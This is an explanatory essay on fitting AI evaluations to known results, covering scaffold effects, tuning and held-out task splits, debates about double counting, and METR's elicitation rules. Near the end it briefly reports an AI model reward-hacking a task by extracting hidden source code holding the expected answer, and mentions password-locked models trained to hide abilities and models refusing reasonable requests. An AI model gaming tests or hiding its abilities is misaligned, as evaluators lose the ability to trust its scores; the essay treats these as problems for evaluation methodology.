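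The software defect was that Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which crashed the run. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's crashes came under the two scaffolds with a separate planning step, so counting crashes as failures lowers those scaffolds' scores. On the harder questions, where those scaffolds were ahead of the plain loop, this narrows Opus's gap from 28 points (84% against 56%) in a slice without the crashed runs to 14 in the primary slice, which includes them. On the easier questions, where the plain loop was ahead, counting the crashes widens the gap from 3 points to 13.

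Crashes should be counted when estimating what a user of that software would have experienced. There is reason to leave them out when comparing the scaffolds themselves, but under the two planning scaffolds, about a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions did not finish, and those runs may not have been typical.

The plain loop's different tools may account for much of the 28 points, because in Starace's statistical analysis the two scaffolds with identical tools gave Opus almost equal advantages over the plain loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison because the defect did not affect it. On the harder questions, it scored 86% with the scaffold that writes a full plan first and 75% with the one that has a planner, an actor and a rater. Those two scaffolds had the same tools, but the scores' margins of error overlap.

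Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The result was the opposite on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of the five models once the runs with the defect were excluded.

Studies of coding have found much smaller effects. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat a plain loop in 50.7% of samples for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rate for the same model, but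 differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. Under a tight token budget, such a large difference in token use could easily affect scores.

Gringras found that most scaffolds made little difference to measured safety on average. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and the refusal of harmless or harmful requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. A scaffold that loops through reasoning and simple tools lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, as did one in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Both effects were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

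The other scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts and passes each part to a separate call to the model. This usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the model was answering open questions. Gringras then gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Changing the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on the safety benchmarks that showed a clear effect and on a test of general knowledge. A scaffold that passed on the whole question made almost no difference. The models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without it in multiple-choice form, and 837 against 843 in open form. The two formats had different graders, so the measured effect of format includes the effect of changing graders.

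These results are compatible with Starace's. GAIA questions require a model to find things on the web, and a scaffold can make that easier or harder. Most of Gringras's questions need only one reply, the scaffolds had no web search, and about three quarters of the runs in the simple loop used no tool. The averages also don't show how much the effects differed between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models barely changed.

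When the scaffold changes, rankings may be easier to predict than scores. Ndzomga set aside all the systems built on one scaffold, used the remaining systems to choose a subset of tasks, and predicted how the missing systems would perform on the full benchmark. The best way of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs of systems in the right order. The predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation between systems, compared with 90% when Ndzomga set aside one system at a time.

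However, Ndzomga was testing whether a few tasks can stand in for many when a new scaffold arrives. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) directly examines a separate question, whether models keep their order when they move from one scaffold to another. On a scale from 0 (the order on one scaffold does not match the order on another) to 1 (the orders match completely), its estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one that asks models to reproduce published research. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the true value for the web-browsing benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Still, a ranking that holds across scaffolds on one benchmark may not do so on another.

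Liu and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their leaderboard data. The gap between two scaffolds shifted by 15 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, enough to change which scaffold scored higher. Because the effect measured on one model may have the opposite sign on the next, an evaluator cannot make a table of scaffold effects like the one where a solar modeller can look up how far a 1% change in the mixing-length parameter will shrink the star.

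### Three reasons for changing the settings

Some evaluators raise a setting until performance stops improving. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens in Claude Code. Its results had not clearly levelled off, so METR ran the test again with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not limiting the model's performance. This procedure has no observed target, because METR compared the model's result only with its earlier result and would have accepted any value at which it levelled off. Such a result is best read as a minimum, since a better prompt or scaffold might raise it. Performance may also not level off at any budget the evaluator can test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the latest models were still improving at budgets above 100 million tokens.

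Others adjust a set-up until it reproduces a published score. Epoch AI describes this as routine for independent evaluators of open-weight models, who try one hosting company after another until they get roughly the known result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives a detailed example. When Anthropic was setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's system stopped a program the moment it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

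Anthropic then tested six limits on computing resources, from the strict one to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Above that level, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict one. An evaluator who watched only the score could therefore close a gap of a few points by adding far more memory than was needed to fix the original fault. Anthropic could tell when the fault was fixed because it also tracked infrastructure errors, which are separate from the score.

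An evaluator can also leave the test unchanged and fit a conversion, a rule that turns test results into the rates seen in deployment. The company whose assistant scored 48% on the invented requests and settled 62% of real ones could work out such a rule from earlier versions of the assistant.

Reproducing a published score and fitting a conversion both resemble the solar fit because each has an outside result to match, while raising settings until the score stops improving has none. The main doubt in that case is whether the evaluator tried hard enough, although tuning and reporting on the same tasks can still inflate the score.

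### The Sun and the evaluation, item by item

| | Standard solar model | AI evaluation matched to a known result |
|---|---|---|
| How many quantities can the fit adjust? | Usually three numbers | About ten kinds of setting, some of them free text |
| How many targets must it match? | Three | Often one score or rate |
| Do the adjusted quantities stand for something real? | Starting helium and metals do. The mixing-length parameter is a rough substitute for turbulent gas. | Tools and limits do if they copy a product. A prompt written only for the test does not. |
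| Does theory limit their range? | Partly. Helium must be a possible fraction of the mass, and simulations suggest values for the mixing-length parameter. | Hardly. Cost limits the budgets, but no theory singles out a prompt or a scaffold. |
| Did someone measure the targets independently? | Yes for luminosity and radius. Astronomers still dispute the surface composition. | A deployment rate can be independent. A published score comes from another run of the same benchmark, with its own settings. |
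| Does adjusting them change the thing measured? | No | Yes for the prompt, scaffold, tools and limits. No for the grader, the choice of tasks or a conversion. |

Some of these differences are only matters of degree. Solar modellers fit the mixing-length parameter even though it is not a measurable property of the Sun. A published score is a weaker target than the Sun's luminosity because it depends on someone else's choice of settings, but trying to match it can still expose a broken set-up.

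Having more settings than targets is a more serious problem. Three targets normally determine the solar model's three numbers, so the fitted helium is an estimate of how much helium the Sun started with. With ten settings and one target, many combinations give the same match. The company's evaluator could have raised the result from 48% to 62% by loosening the grader alone, or perhaps by allowing more turns alone. Both versions would match the company's figure. But if the next assistant works faster and makes just as many mistakes, the extra turns will matter less to it while the looser grader will still accept its mistakes, so one version may show an improvement that the other doesn't.

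The analogy fails when an adjustment changes the thing being measured. Changing the mixing-length parameter does nothing to the Sun, but changing a scaffold produces a different AI system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour in use as a function of the model, its scaffolding and the context of use. It describes two hypothetical medical assistants built on the same model. Asked about a drug interaction, one passes the question straight to the model and returns the answer. The other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. An evaluator who started with the first assistant and added required questions until its behaviour matched a hospital's records would have built the second assistant, and the match would be no evidence about the first.

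If the evaluation concerns a particular product, the evaluator can avoid this problem by copying the product's prompt, scaffold, tools and limits and keeping them fixed. The evaluator can still adjust the grader, the choice of tasks and any conversion, since none of these alters the product. If the evaluation concerns the underlying model, there is no single scaffold to copy. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models under several scaffolds, and their results support this. On a scale where 1 means that a ranking contains no noise, nine benchmarks scored at least 0.93 for ranking particular pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would have raised the figures for models by at most about 0.10.

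## Deciding whether a good fit is itself evidence

A solar model's match to the observations it was fitted to is no evidence for the model. Many scientists generalise this into a rule that data used to fit a model can never also count in its favour, and they call breaking the rule double counting. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, quote a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report as saying that agreement with an observation that modellers have tuned to "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

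If the rule has no exceptions, an evaluator who fits a test to known results learns nothing about the test from the fit, however many results the test reproduces. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the rule is right.

### Why fitted data seem not to count

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, explains the rule with an old argument about fossils. A creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can add that God put fossil-shaped marks in the rocks at the same time. This version of creationism fits every fossil ever found, but it would have fitted any other fossils just as well, because each new find sets another free parameter, namely what God chose to put in that rock.

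The remedy, which philosophers call use-novelty, is to count evidence only if the theory implies it and nobody used it to construct that version of the theory. The date of discovery is irrelevant. Astronomers knew about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but the anomaly still supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to build it. Likewise, a score published last year can be an independent test of an evaluation if the evaluator chose the settings without using that score.

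Worrall thinks that data used to fit a value can support that value, if the underlying theory is already accepted. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepted that light is a wave could shine sodium light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright bands behind them and calculate the wavelength. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength, given that light is a wave. It does not support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would only have led to a different wavelength. Matching a published score can likewise suggest which token budget the other team used, if both teams ran essentially the same test, but it is not evidence that the test measures anything useful.

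Some philosophers go further and argue that facts built into a hypothesis cannot support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Ronald Giere's argument that this is because such facts "had no chance of refuting" the hypothesis. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, replacing each one, and 300 are black. They would naturally conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. That hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, and the draws support it strongly. Howson argues that Giere confused the experiment with its result. The hypothesis has a fixed content, and the same experiment could have produced 600 black tickets, which would have counted heavily against it. Worrall can accept the example because Howson assumes the draws are fair, just as the physicist assumed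 the wave theory.

### Asking whether an error would have shown

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, rejects the rule but accepts the reason for it. She argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets both conditions severe.

Mayo changed her mind about double counting after someone dented her 1976 Camaro. She looked near the scene for a car with a tail fin that matched the shape of the dent. The police then had the driver back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly, and it had silver paint chips on it. The dent was used both to find the suspect and to convict him, but the wrong car would almost certainly not have fitted.

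A researcher who checks 20 unrelated factors for a correlation and reports whichever one passes the usual 5% threshold also uses the same data twice, once to choose the correlation and once to support it. Here, the double use makes the result poor evidence, because even if none of the correlations is real, 20 independent checks have about a 64% chance of producing at least one that passes.

A test on new data is not necessarily severe either. The fit did not use measurements of the Sun's pp neutrinos, but a model with the right luminosity was nearly certain to match them.

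Mayo also answers an objection that Hitchcock and Sober raise in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Whatever is on a scale, some weight will always fit the reading. Since a fit is guaranteed, weighing something would seem to fail Mayo's second condition, which is absurd. Mayo replies that although a good scale is certain to show some weight, what matters is that it is very unlikely to show three kilograms if the object does not weigh about three kilograms.

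The same distinction applies to a fitted evaluation. An evaluator with enough settings to adjust will nearly always find a combination that matches a published score. This is harmless in itself, but the match is not evidence that the evaluation is good if a bad one would have matched just as easily.

How strongly a good fit counts as evidence depends heavily on when the evaluator stops. If a statistician fixes the sample size in advance, a 95% confidence interval will miss the true value 5% of the time. If the statistician instead keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero, it eventually will, even if the true value is zero. An evaluator who keeps changing settings and stops at the first match is doing something similar. Mayo concedes that in many cases, even in statistics, there is no general method for calculating how much this sort of double use of data weakens a test.

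### The Bayesian reply

Steele and Werndl defend double counting on different grounds. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence *E* favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies whatever odds a person gave beforehand:

Pr(H₁ | E) / Pr(H₂ | E) = [Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)] × [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)]

A model with a free parameter is a family of hypotheses, one for each value of the parameter. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the data most probable. We can also use the same data to compare one family with another. The probability of the data under a whole family is the average of its probability under each member, weighted by how plausible that member was before the data came in. This average can be higher for one family than another because its members fit better on average, or because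 the members that fit well were more plausible beforehand.

One of their examples is a 2002 climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared models that included both natural and human influences on temperature with models that included only human ones. They used the temperature record to fit two uncertain quantities, the cooling effect of airborne particles and the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All the best-fitting versions included both kinds of influence. The same record thus favoured the models with both influences and halved the plausible range for the cooling effect.

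Steele and Werndl still forbid one kind of double use. A detective who suspects a wealthy guest because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as a further reason for suspicion. The same evidence can raise the probability of the guest's guilt only once.

### A line and a curve

A small example makes the disagreement easier to judge. It uses two models with one free parameter each, the straight line *y* = *mt* and the curve *y* = *nt*², both from Werndl's lecture slides *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*. Suppose there are three observations, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1.

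| *t* | Observed *y* | Line with *m* = 2 | Curve with *n* = 0.735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.61 |

The line fits exactly when *m* is 2. For the curve, the best value of *n* is the one that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

*n* = (1×2 + 4×4 + 9×6) / (1 + 16 + 81) = 72/98 ≈ 0.735

This leaves a squared error of about 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 3.1. With normally distributed errors of this size, the probability of the data is proportional to *e* to the power of minus half the squared error. The data are therefore about *e*^1.55, or 4.7, times as probable under the best line as under the best curve. All three points were used to fit both models, yet they are still evidence for the line over the curve.

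Now suppose only the first observation is available. The line fits it exactly with *m* = 2, and the curve fits it exactly with *n* = 2. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observation doesn't favour either model. Each model has one parameter to adjust and one observation to match, so neither could have failed to fit.

The figure of 4.7 compares only the best version of each model, whereas a full Bayesian comparison averages over all versions. If every value of *m* and *n* from 0 to 4 was equally plausible beforehand, the three points favour the line by about 12.5 to 1. Averaging helps the line because it fits tolerably well over a range of *m* about 2.6 times as wide as the corresponding range of *n*. With the first point alone, the ratio is still exactly 1.

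But the average depends on what was plausible beforehand. If there had been good reason to expect *n* to lie between 0 and 1, the three points would favour the line by only about 3 to 1, because a larger share of the plausible curves would fit them. The first point alone would now favour the line by about 1.8 to 1, because the curve would need an implausible *n* to match it. This is the second way a family can win. Critics of the Bayesian approach can object that two people with different expectations can draw different conclusions from the same fit.

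Counting the evidence twice would mean multiplying 4.7 by itself and reporting odds of 22 to 1, as if there had been six observations.

Worrall would instead use only the first point to fix each parameter, since one point is enough, and test the models on the other two. The line then correctly predicts 4 and 6, while the curve, with *n* fixed at 2, predicts 8 and 18. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, agree that dividing the data this way can work for models without random error, the kind Worrall mainly discusses. When there is random error, however, it discards information about the parameter. With *n* fixed at exactly 2, the curve seems to fit very badly, but with *n* = 0.735 it comes within 1.3 of every point.

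Worrall and the Bayesians disagree less than they seem to. Steele and Werndl describe the philosopher Schurz's suggestion that Worrall's examples all involve theories flexible enough to fit any possible data equally well. Werndl's slides give the example of a polynomial with 100 free parameters, which will fit any 100 data points. In such cases a Bayesian usually agrees with Worrall that the fit is no evidence for the model, though Worrall would say that double counting is forbidden, and the Bayesian would say that it is permitted but achieves nothing.

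### What cross-validation keeps of the rule

In their later paper, Steele and Werndl find partial support for the common view in cross-validation, a standard method for estimating how well a fitted model will predict new data. The modeller leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing observation and records the error. After repeating this for every observation, the modeller averages the errors.

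In the example, the line fitted to any two points predicts the third exactly. The curve does much worse. Without the point at *t* = 3, the best *n* is 1.06, so the curve predicts 9.5 instead of 6. Leaving out either of the other points gives an error of about 1.3. The average error is 2.0, compared with 1.0 when the curve is fitted to all three points. The ordinary fit made the curve look better than it was because the curve had already been adjusted to fit the points it was tested on.

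A model overfits when it follows the noise in its data too closely, and extra parameters make this easier. Steele and Werndl show this with six data points and two models, one with two free parameters and the other with an additional variable and a third parameter. The larger model fits the six points slightly better, with a mean squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. It cannot fit worse, because setting its third parameter to zero gives the smaller model. But in cross-validation its average error is 19.0, against 13.8 for the smaller model.

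Cross-validation is therefore consistent with Worrall's view that a fitted version should be judged on data that were not used to fit it. It still allows double counting, because once the modeller has chosen between the models, the final fit uses all the data, including every test point.

The Akaike information criterion does without new data altogether. It scores each model on the same data that fitted it, then adds a penalty for its free parameters. In the version for small samples, with *p* parameters and *n* data points, the penalty is

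*p*/*n* + *p*(*p* + 1) / [*n*(*n* − *p* − 1)]

A lower total is better. In the example with six points, the third parameter improves the fit part of the score by less than 0.01 but raises the penalty from 0.67 to 1.5, so the smaller model again scores better. Steele and Werndl note that as the number of data points grows, this criterion and cross-validation give nearly the same answers.

Both methods assume that the observations are independent and that future ones will come from the same source. For an AI evaluation, they can estimate how well a fitted set-up will do on more tasks of the same kind, but not how well it will do if the users or the model change.

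Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a flawed method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. This would also explain why predictions are so persuasive to outsiders, who often can't see how someone arrived at a theory. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss more, because the earlier successes suggest a reliable method. An evaluator who announces the settings before comparing results gives readers some of the same reassurance.

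On the other side, Dellsén (2021) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree.

### One score or thirty results

The different views agree that an evaluation's fit to observed behaviour is evidence to the extent that the fit could have failed and that rival explanations fit worse.

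Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 74% on a benchmark. An outside evaluator first gets 66%, then adjusts several settings, including the grader, until the result is 74%. The evaluator may have reproduced the developer's test, or the grader may be accepting enough wrong answers to offset the correct ones that the scaffold still loses. Both explanations lead to 74%, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for the line and the curve with only one point.

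Failing to match the score would have been more informative. If no reasonable settings had produced more than 70%, the evaluator would have had reason to suspect a fault in the set-up or in the published figure. The match rules out only the explanations that could not have produced 74%. To choose among the rest, the evaluator needs evidence besides the score, such as the infrastructure errors that Anthropic counted or a sample of answers marked by hand.

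Now suppose a company handles thirty kinds of customer request and knows what share of each its AI assistant settles without human help, ranging from 15% to 95%. An evaluator builds a test with all thirty kinds and adjusts two settings, the number of turns and the strictness of the grader, keeping their values the same for all thirty kinds. Adjusting two settings can guarantee roughly two matches, so the test could still get the other 28 or so wrong. If it reproduces all thirty shares to within their margins of error, that is substantial evidence that it captures what makes some requests harder than others for this assistant.

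The evidence is stronger still if a rival test does worse. Suppose each comparison has a standard error of 3 percentage points and the first test typically misses by 3 points. A second test, made from shorter and tidier requests, typically misses by 4 points even with its own best values for the same two settings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the thirty results favour the first test by more than 100,000 to 1.

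That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, however. If the errors come in three groups of ten, and those within each group rise and fall together, there are only about three independent results and the odds drop to around 3 to 1. If all thirty shares had been close to 62%, the evaluator could have matched them with a test that gave every kind of request the same score, which takes only one setting. If the evaluator also tried fifty prompts and kept the best, the fit had more freedom than the two reported settings suggest.

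Odds of 100,000 to 1 still compare only these two tests. Steele and Werndl warn that it is much harder to compare a model with every possible alternative, because no one can say how probable the data would be under an explanation no one has thought of. The company's thirty results might fit a third test better than either of these.

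## Tuning on one set of tasks and reporting on another

An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. Evaluators usually avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and reporting the result on another. Cross-validation uses the same idea but rotates which tasks are held out, while evaluators normally hold out one fixed set until the end.

### The three-way split

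The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, described the procedure in its July 2026 guidance. The network asks evaluators to divide a benchmark's tasks into three non-overlapping sets.

The exploratory set contains only two to five tasks. The evaluator experiments on it by hand, reads what the model does, and compares the results with published scores. The tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, is for comparing prompts, parameters and other settings. The remaining 20 to 30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator doesn't look at during tuning and uses only for the final result. These percentages are a rule of thumb. According to a footnote, the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.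 The network describes tuning and reporting on the same data as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and why they chose the final one, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

The network credits the three-way split to AISI's elicitation protocol. According to the network's summary, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. They must also prevent data leakage, which here means information about the evaluation tasks reaching whoever does the tuning. A random split may not prevent this. If ten tasks involve the same piece of software and seven of them are in the tuning set, a prompt with hints about that software will also help on the other three.

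The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar topics in AI 800-2. It released an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. AI 800-2 covers AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, while the network mostly left them for later. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

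The network drew on NIST's draft for its principles of evaluation design. One of these, comparability, limits what an evaluator may tune. Prompts can differ between models if the aim is to get each model's best performance, but the grader and its criteria should be the same for all of them. Otherwise, one model might score higher only because it was graded more leniently.

### Twenty settings that are equally good

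Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks left after exploration and puts 75 in the tuning set and 25 in the evaluation set. The evaluator tries twenty settings on the 75 tasks. The model's true accuracy is 50% under every setting, so the choice makes no difference, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

Each setting's score on 75 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 75), or about 5.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best setting therefore appears to score about

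50 + 1.87 × 5.8 ≈ 61%

Choosing that setting is harmless because it is as good as the others, but reporting 61% would be a mistake. Its expected score on the 25 fresh tasks is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 points.

The 61% figure applies if the twenty settings' errors are independent. In practice their scores tend to rise and fall together, because some tasks are hard whatever the prompt. If the correlation between any two settings' scores is 0.5, the best one appears to score about 58%.

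The split makes the reported score less precise. A 95% confidence interval from 25 tasks extends about 20 points either side of the score, twice as far as one from 100 tasks. In this example, the split doesn't reduce the typical error (the root mean square) either. Tuning and reporting on all 100 tasks would have given a best score of about 59%, with a typical error of 9.7 points, compared with 10 points with the split.

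With the split, however, the score is as likely to be too low as too high, and the stated margin of error is correct. Without it, the score is almost certain to be too high, and the evaluator would report a standard error of only 5 points, giving a supposed 95% interval that would miss the true 50% about 40% of the time. Averaging over many models or benchmarks would gradually remove the split's error, but not the bias from reporting the best of twenty.

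The tuning set gets most of the tasks because settings are rarely all equal, and small differences are hard to detect. Suppose one of the twenty settings has a true accuracy of 60% and the other nineteen are still at 50%. If errors are independent, the better setting scores highest a little under half the time with 75 tuning tasks, and about 22% of the time with 25. Moving tasks from the tuning set to the evaluation set would measure the chosen setting more precisely, but the wrong setting would be chosen more often.

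### Looking at the evaluation set again

The 25 tasks give an unbiased result only if the evaluator doesn't use them to choose anything. Suppose the evaluator can't decide between five finalists, runs them all on the evaluation set and reports the highest score. With equally good settings and independent errors, the expected results are:

| Settings compared on the 25 evaluation tasks | Expected score of the best |
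|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 20 | 69% |

Comparing five settings on the evaluation set inflates the score slightly more than comparing twenty on the tuning set did. The evaluation set is smaller, so luck affects each score more.

Repeated testing on the reporting tasks is harder to notice when the tests happen one at a time. An evaluator gets 44%, decides that something must be wrong with the prompt, revises it on the tuning set and tests again. If the evaluator stops at the first score of 60% or more, each equally good version has about a 21% chance of ending the search. The search takes around five tries on average, and the final report may mention only the last.

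Once a result on the evaluation set has influenced a setting, the tasks in that set become tuning tasks, and an unbiased score requires new ones. If no unused tasks are left, the evaluator can at least report how many versions they ran on the old ones.

Keeping the tasks secret solves only part of this problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, so developers cannot train on the questions. But any secret test that returns a score still gives developers something to tune on, so the number of submissions also matters.

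### Repairs at test time

The rule against changing anything after seeing the evaluation set also prevents evaluators from correcting their own mistakes. For example, a model may fail a held-back task because the evaluator's software cut off the last line of the instructions. The rule would keep that failure in the score, although it reflects a fault in the software rather than the model's ability.

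In its 2024 guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR made an exception for such cases. It recommended improving the set-up on a "dev suite", the equivalent of a tuning set, and then running a separate test set. How a failure on the test set is handled depends on its cause.

Spurious failures have little to do with the model's capabilities. A small amount of training, a change to the scaffold or a software repair can easily fix them, and the same fix works on almost any other set of tasks. Examples include truncated instructions, refusals on ethical grounds, and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of the token budget left. Evaluators may repair these failures even at test time, by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the problem and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success.

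Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or lose track of something it read earlier. Evaluators should try to reduce these failures on the tuning set, but any that remain on the test set count against the model.

METR also describes "tradeoffs", failures that are easy to correct for one task but may have no correction that works for all tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can either patch these failures at test time or fix the main ones on the tuning set and leave the rest. METR counts some apparent bugs as tradeoffs too. If a browsing tool can't display one website, adding special code for that site would overfit to the task.

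The exception still allows some fitting. Truncated instructions are the easiest case, because an evaluator can find them without knowing whether the model's answer was right, and can search the successful runs for the same fault. An unchecked answer is harder to handle because the evaluator is likely to notice it only when it was wrong, so the model gets another attempt after a wrong guess but keeps the credit for a correct one.

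Rerunning only failed tasks can raise a score considerably by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 25 tasks on any run. If the evaluator declares four failures spurious and reruns them, two will pass on average, adding 8 percentage points even if the repair did nothing. Counting all four as passes without rerunning them would add 16 points. Rerunning every task that the fault could have affected, including those the model passed, would remove this advantage, because chance could then lower the score as well as raise it.

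METR had reason to accept some upward error, since it wanted to estimate the dangerous abilities that someone could draw out of a model with moderate effort. Someone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing, so its refusals are poor evidence that it lacks an ability. The exception makes much less sense for a company choosing a customer-service assistant. If the assistant refuses reasonable requests during the test, it may well refuse them from customers too, and the score should reflect that.

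### METR's safeguards

Under the guidelines, a model's spurious habit should be a mistake that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct. It should also appear several times, mostly in the same direction, as when a model repeatedly assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts and check that each failure counted in the score is explained and belongs there. The evaluators should also run the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities they roughly know, and confirm that the score is reasonable. As an optional further check, METR suggests using a model trained to hide its abilities until it receives a password. Good elicitation should bring out those abilities without the password.

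A tuning score far above the test score is a warning sign of overfitting, particularly if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR advises trying a version less closely fitted to the tuning tasks and seeing whether it does better on the test set. This comparison uses the test set again, so evaluators who switched to reporting the other version's score would need fresh tasks to confirm it.

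Evaluators may not exclude or repeat runs to lower the total score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. It is also stricter about dismissing successes. Evaluators can alter and rerun a successful task only if its code has a clear bug that makes it differ from its specification, or if new human attempts show that it has become much easier.

Most of these safeguards prevent a score from being too low. They suit a test of dangerous abilities, where a developer might prefer a low score, but protect less against an evaluator who wants a high one. METR acknowledges on the page presenting its *Resources* that evaluators would overestimate a model if they wrongly treated its failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they missed fixable ones. When it wrote the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it described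 its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### How METR tests models now

METR still keeps its tuning tasks separate from the tasks it reports on. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, explains that the evaluators use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set.

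These proportions are the reverse of the network's. METR needs less data for tuning because it chooses among a handful of scaffolds. It needs many test tasks because it fits a curve to the results, showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR still makes some judgements after the test runs. It restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, repairs faulty tasks and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Automated searches and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Several people then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

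When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The difficulty was deciding which successes to reject, whereas the 2024 guidelines dealt mainly with failures that evaluators should forgive. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so a setting chosen on the development set may change how much judgement evaluators need when scoring the test set.

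The test set also changes over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR generally removed or changed tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. After the revision, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although some of each change was random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says the revision showed how important it is to define which tasks a suite should represent.

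Repairing a broken task can make every later result more accurate. But evaluators often discover a fault by watching models attempt the task, so the repaired version partly depends on those models. The next model provides a more independent test if METR settles the tasks and scoring rules before seeing its results.

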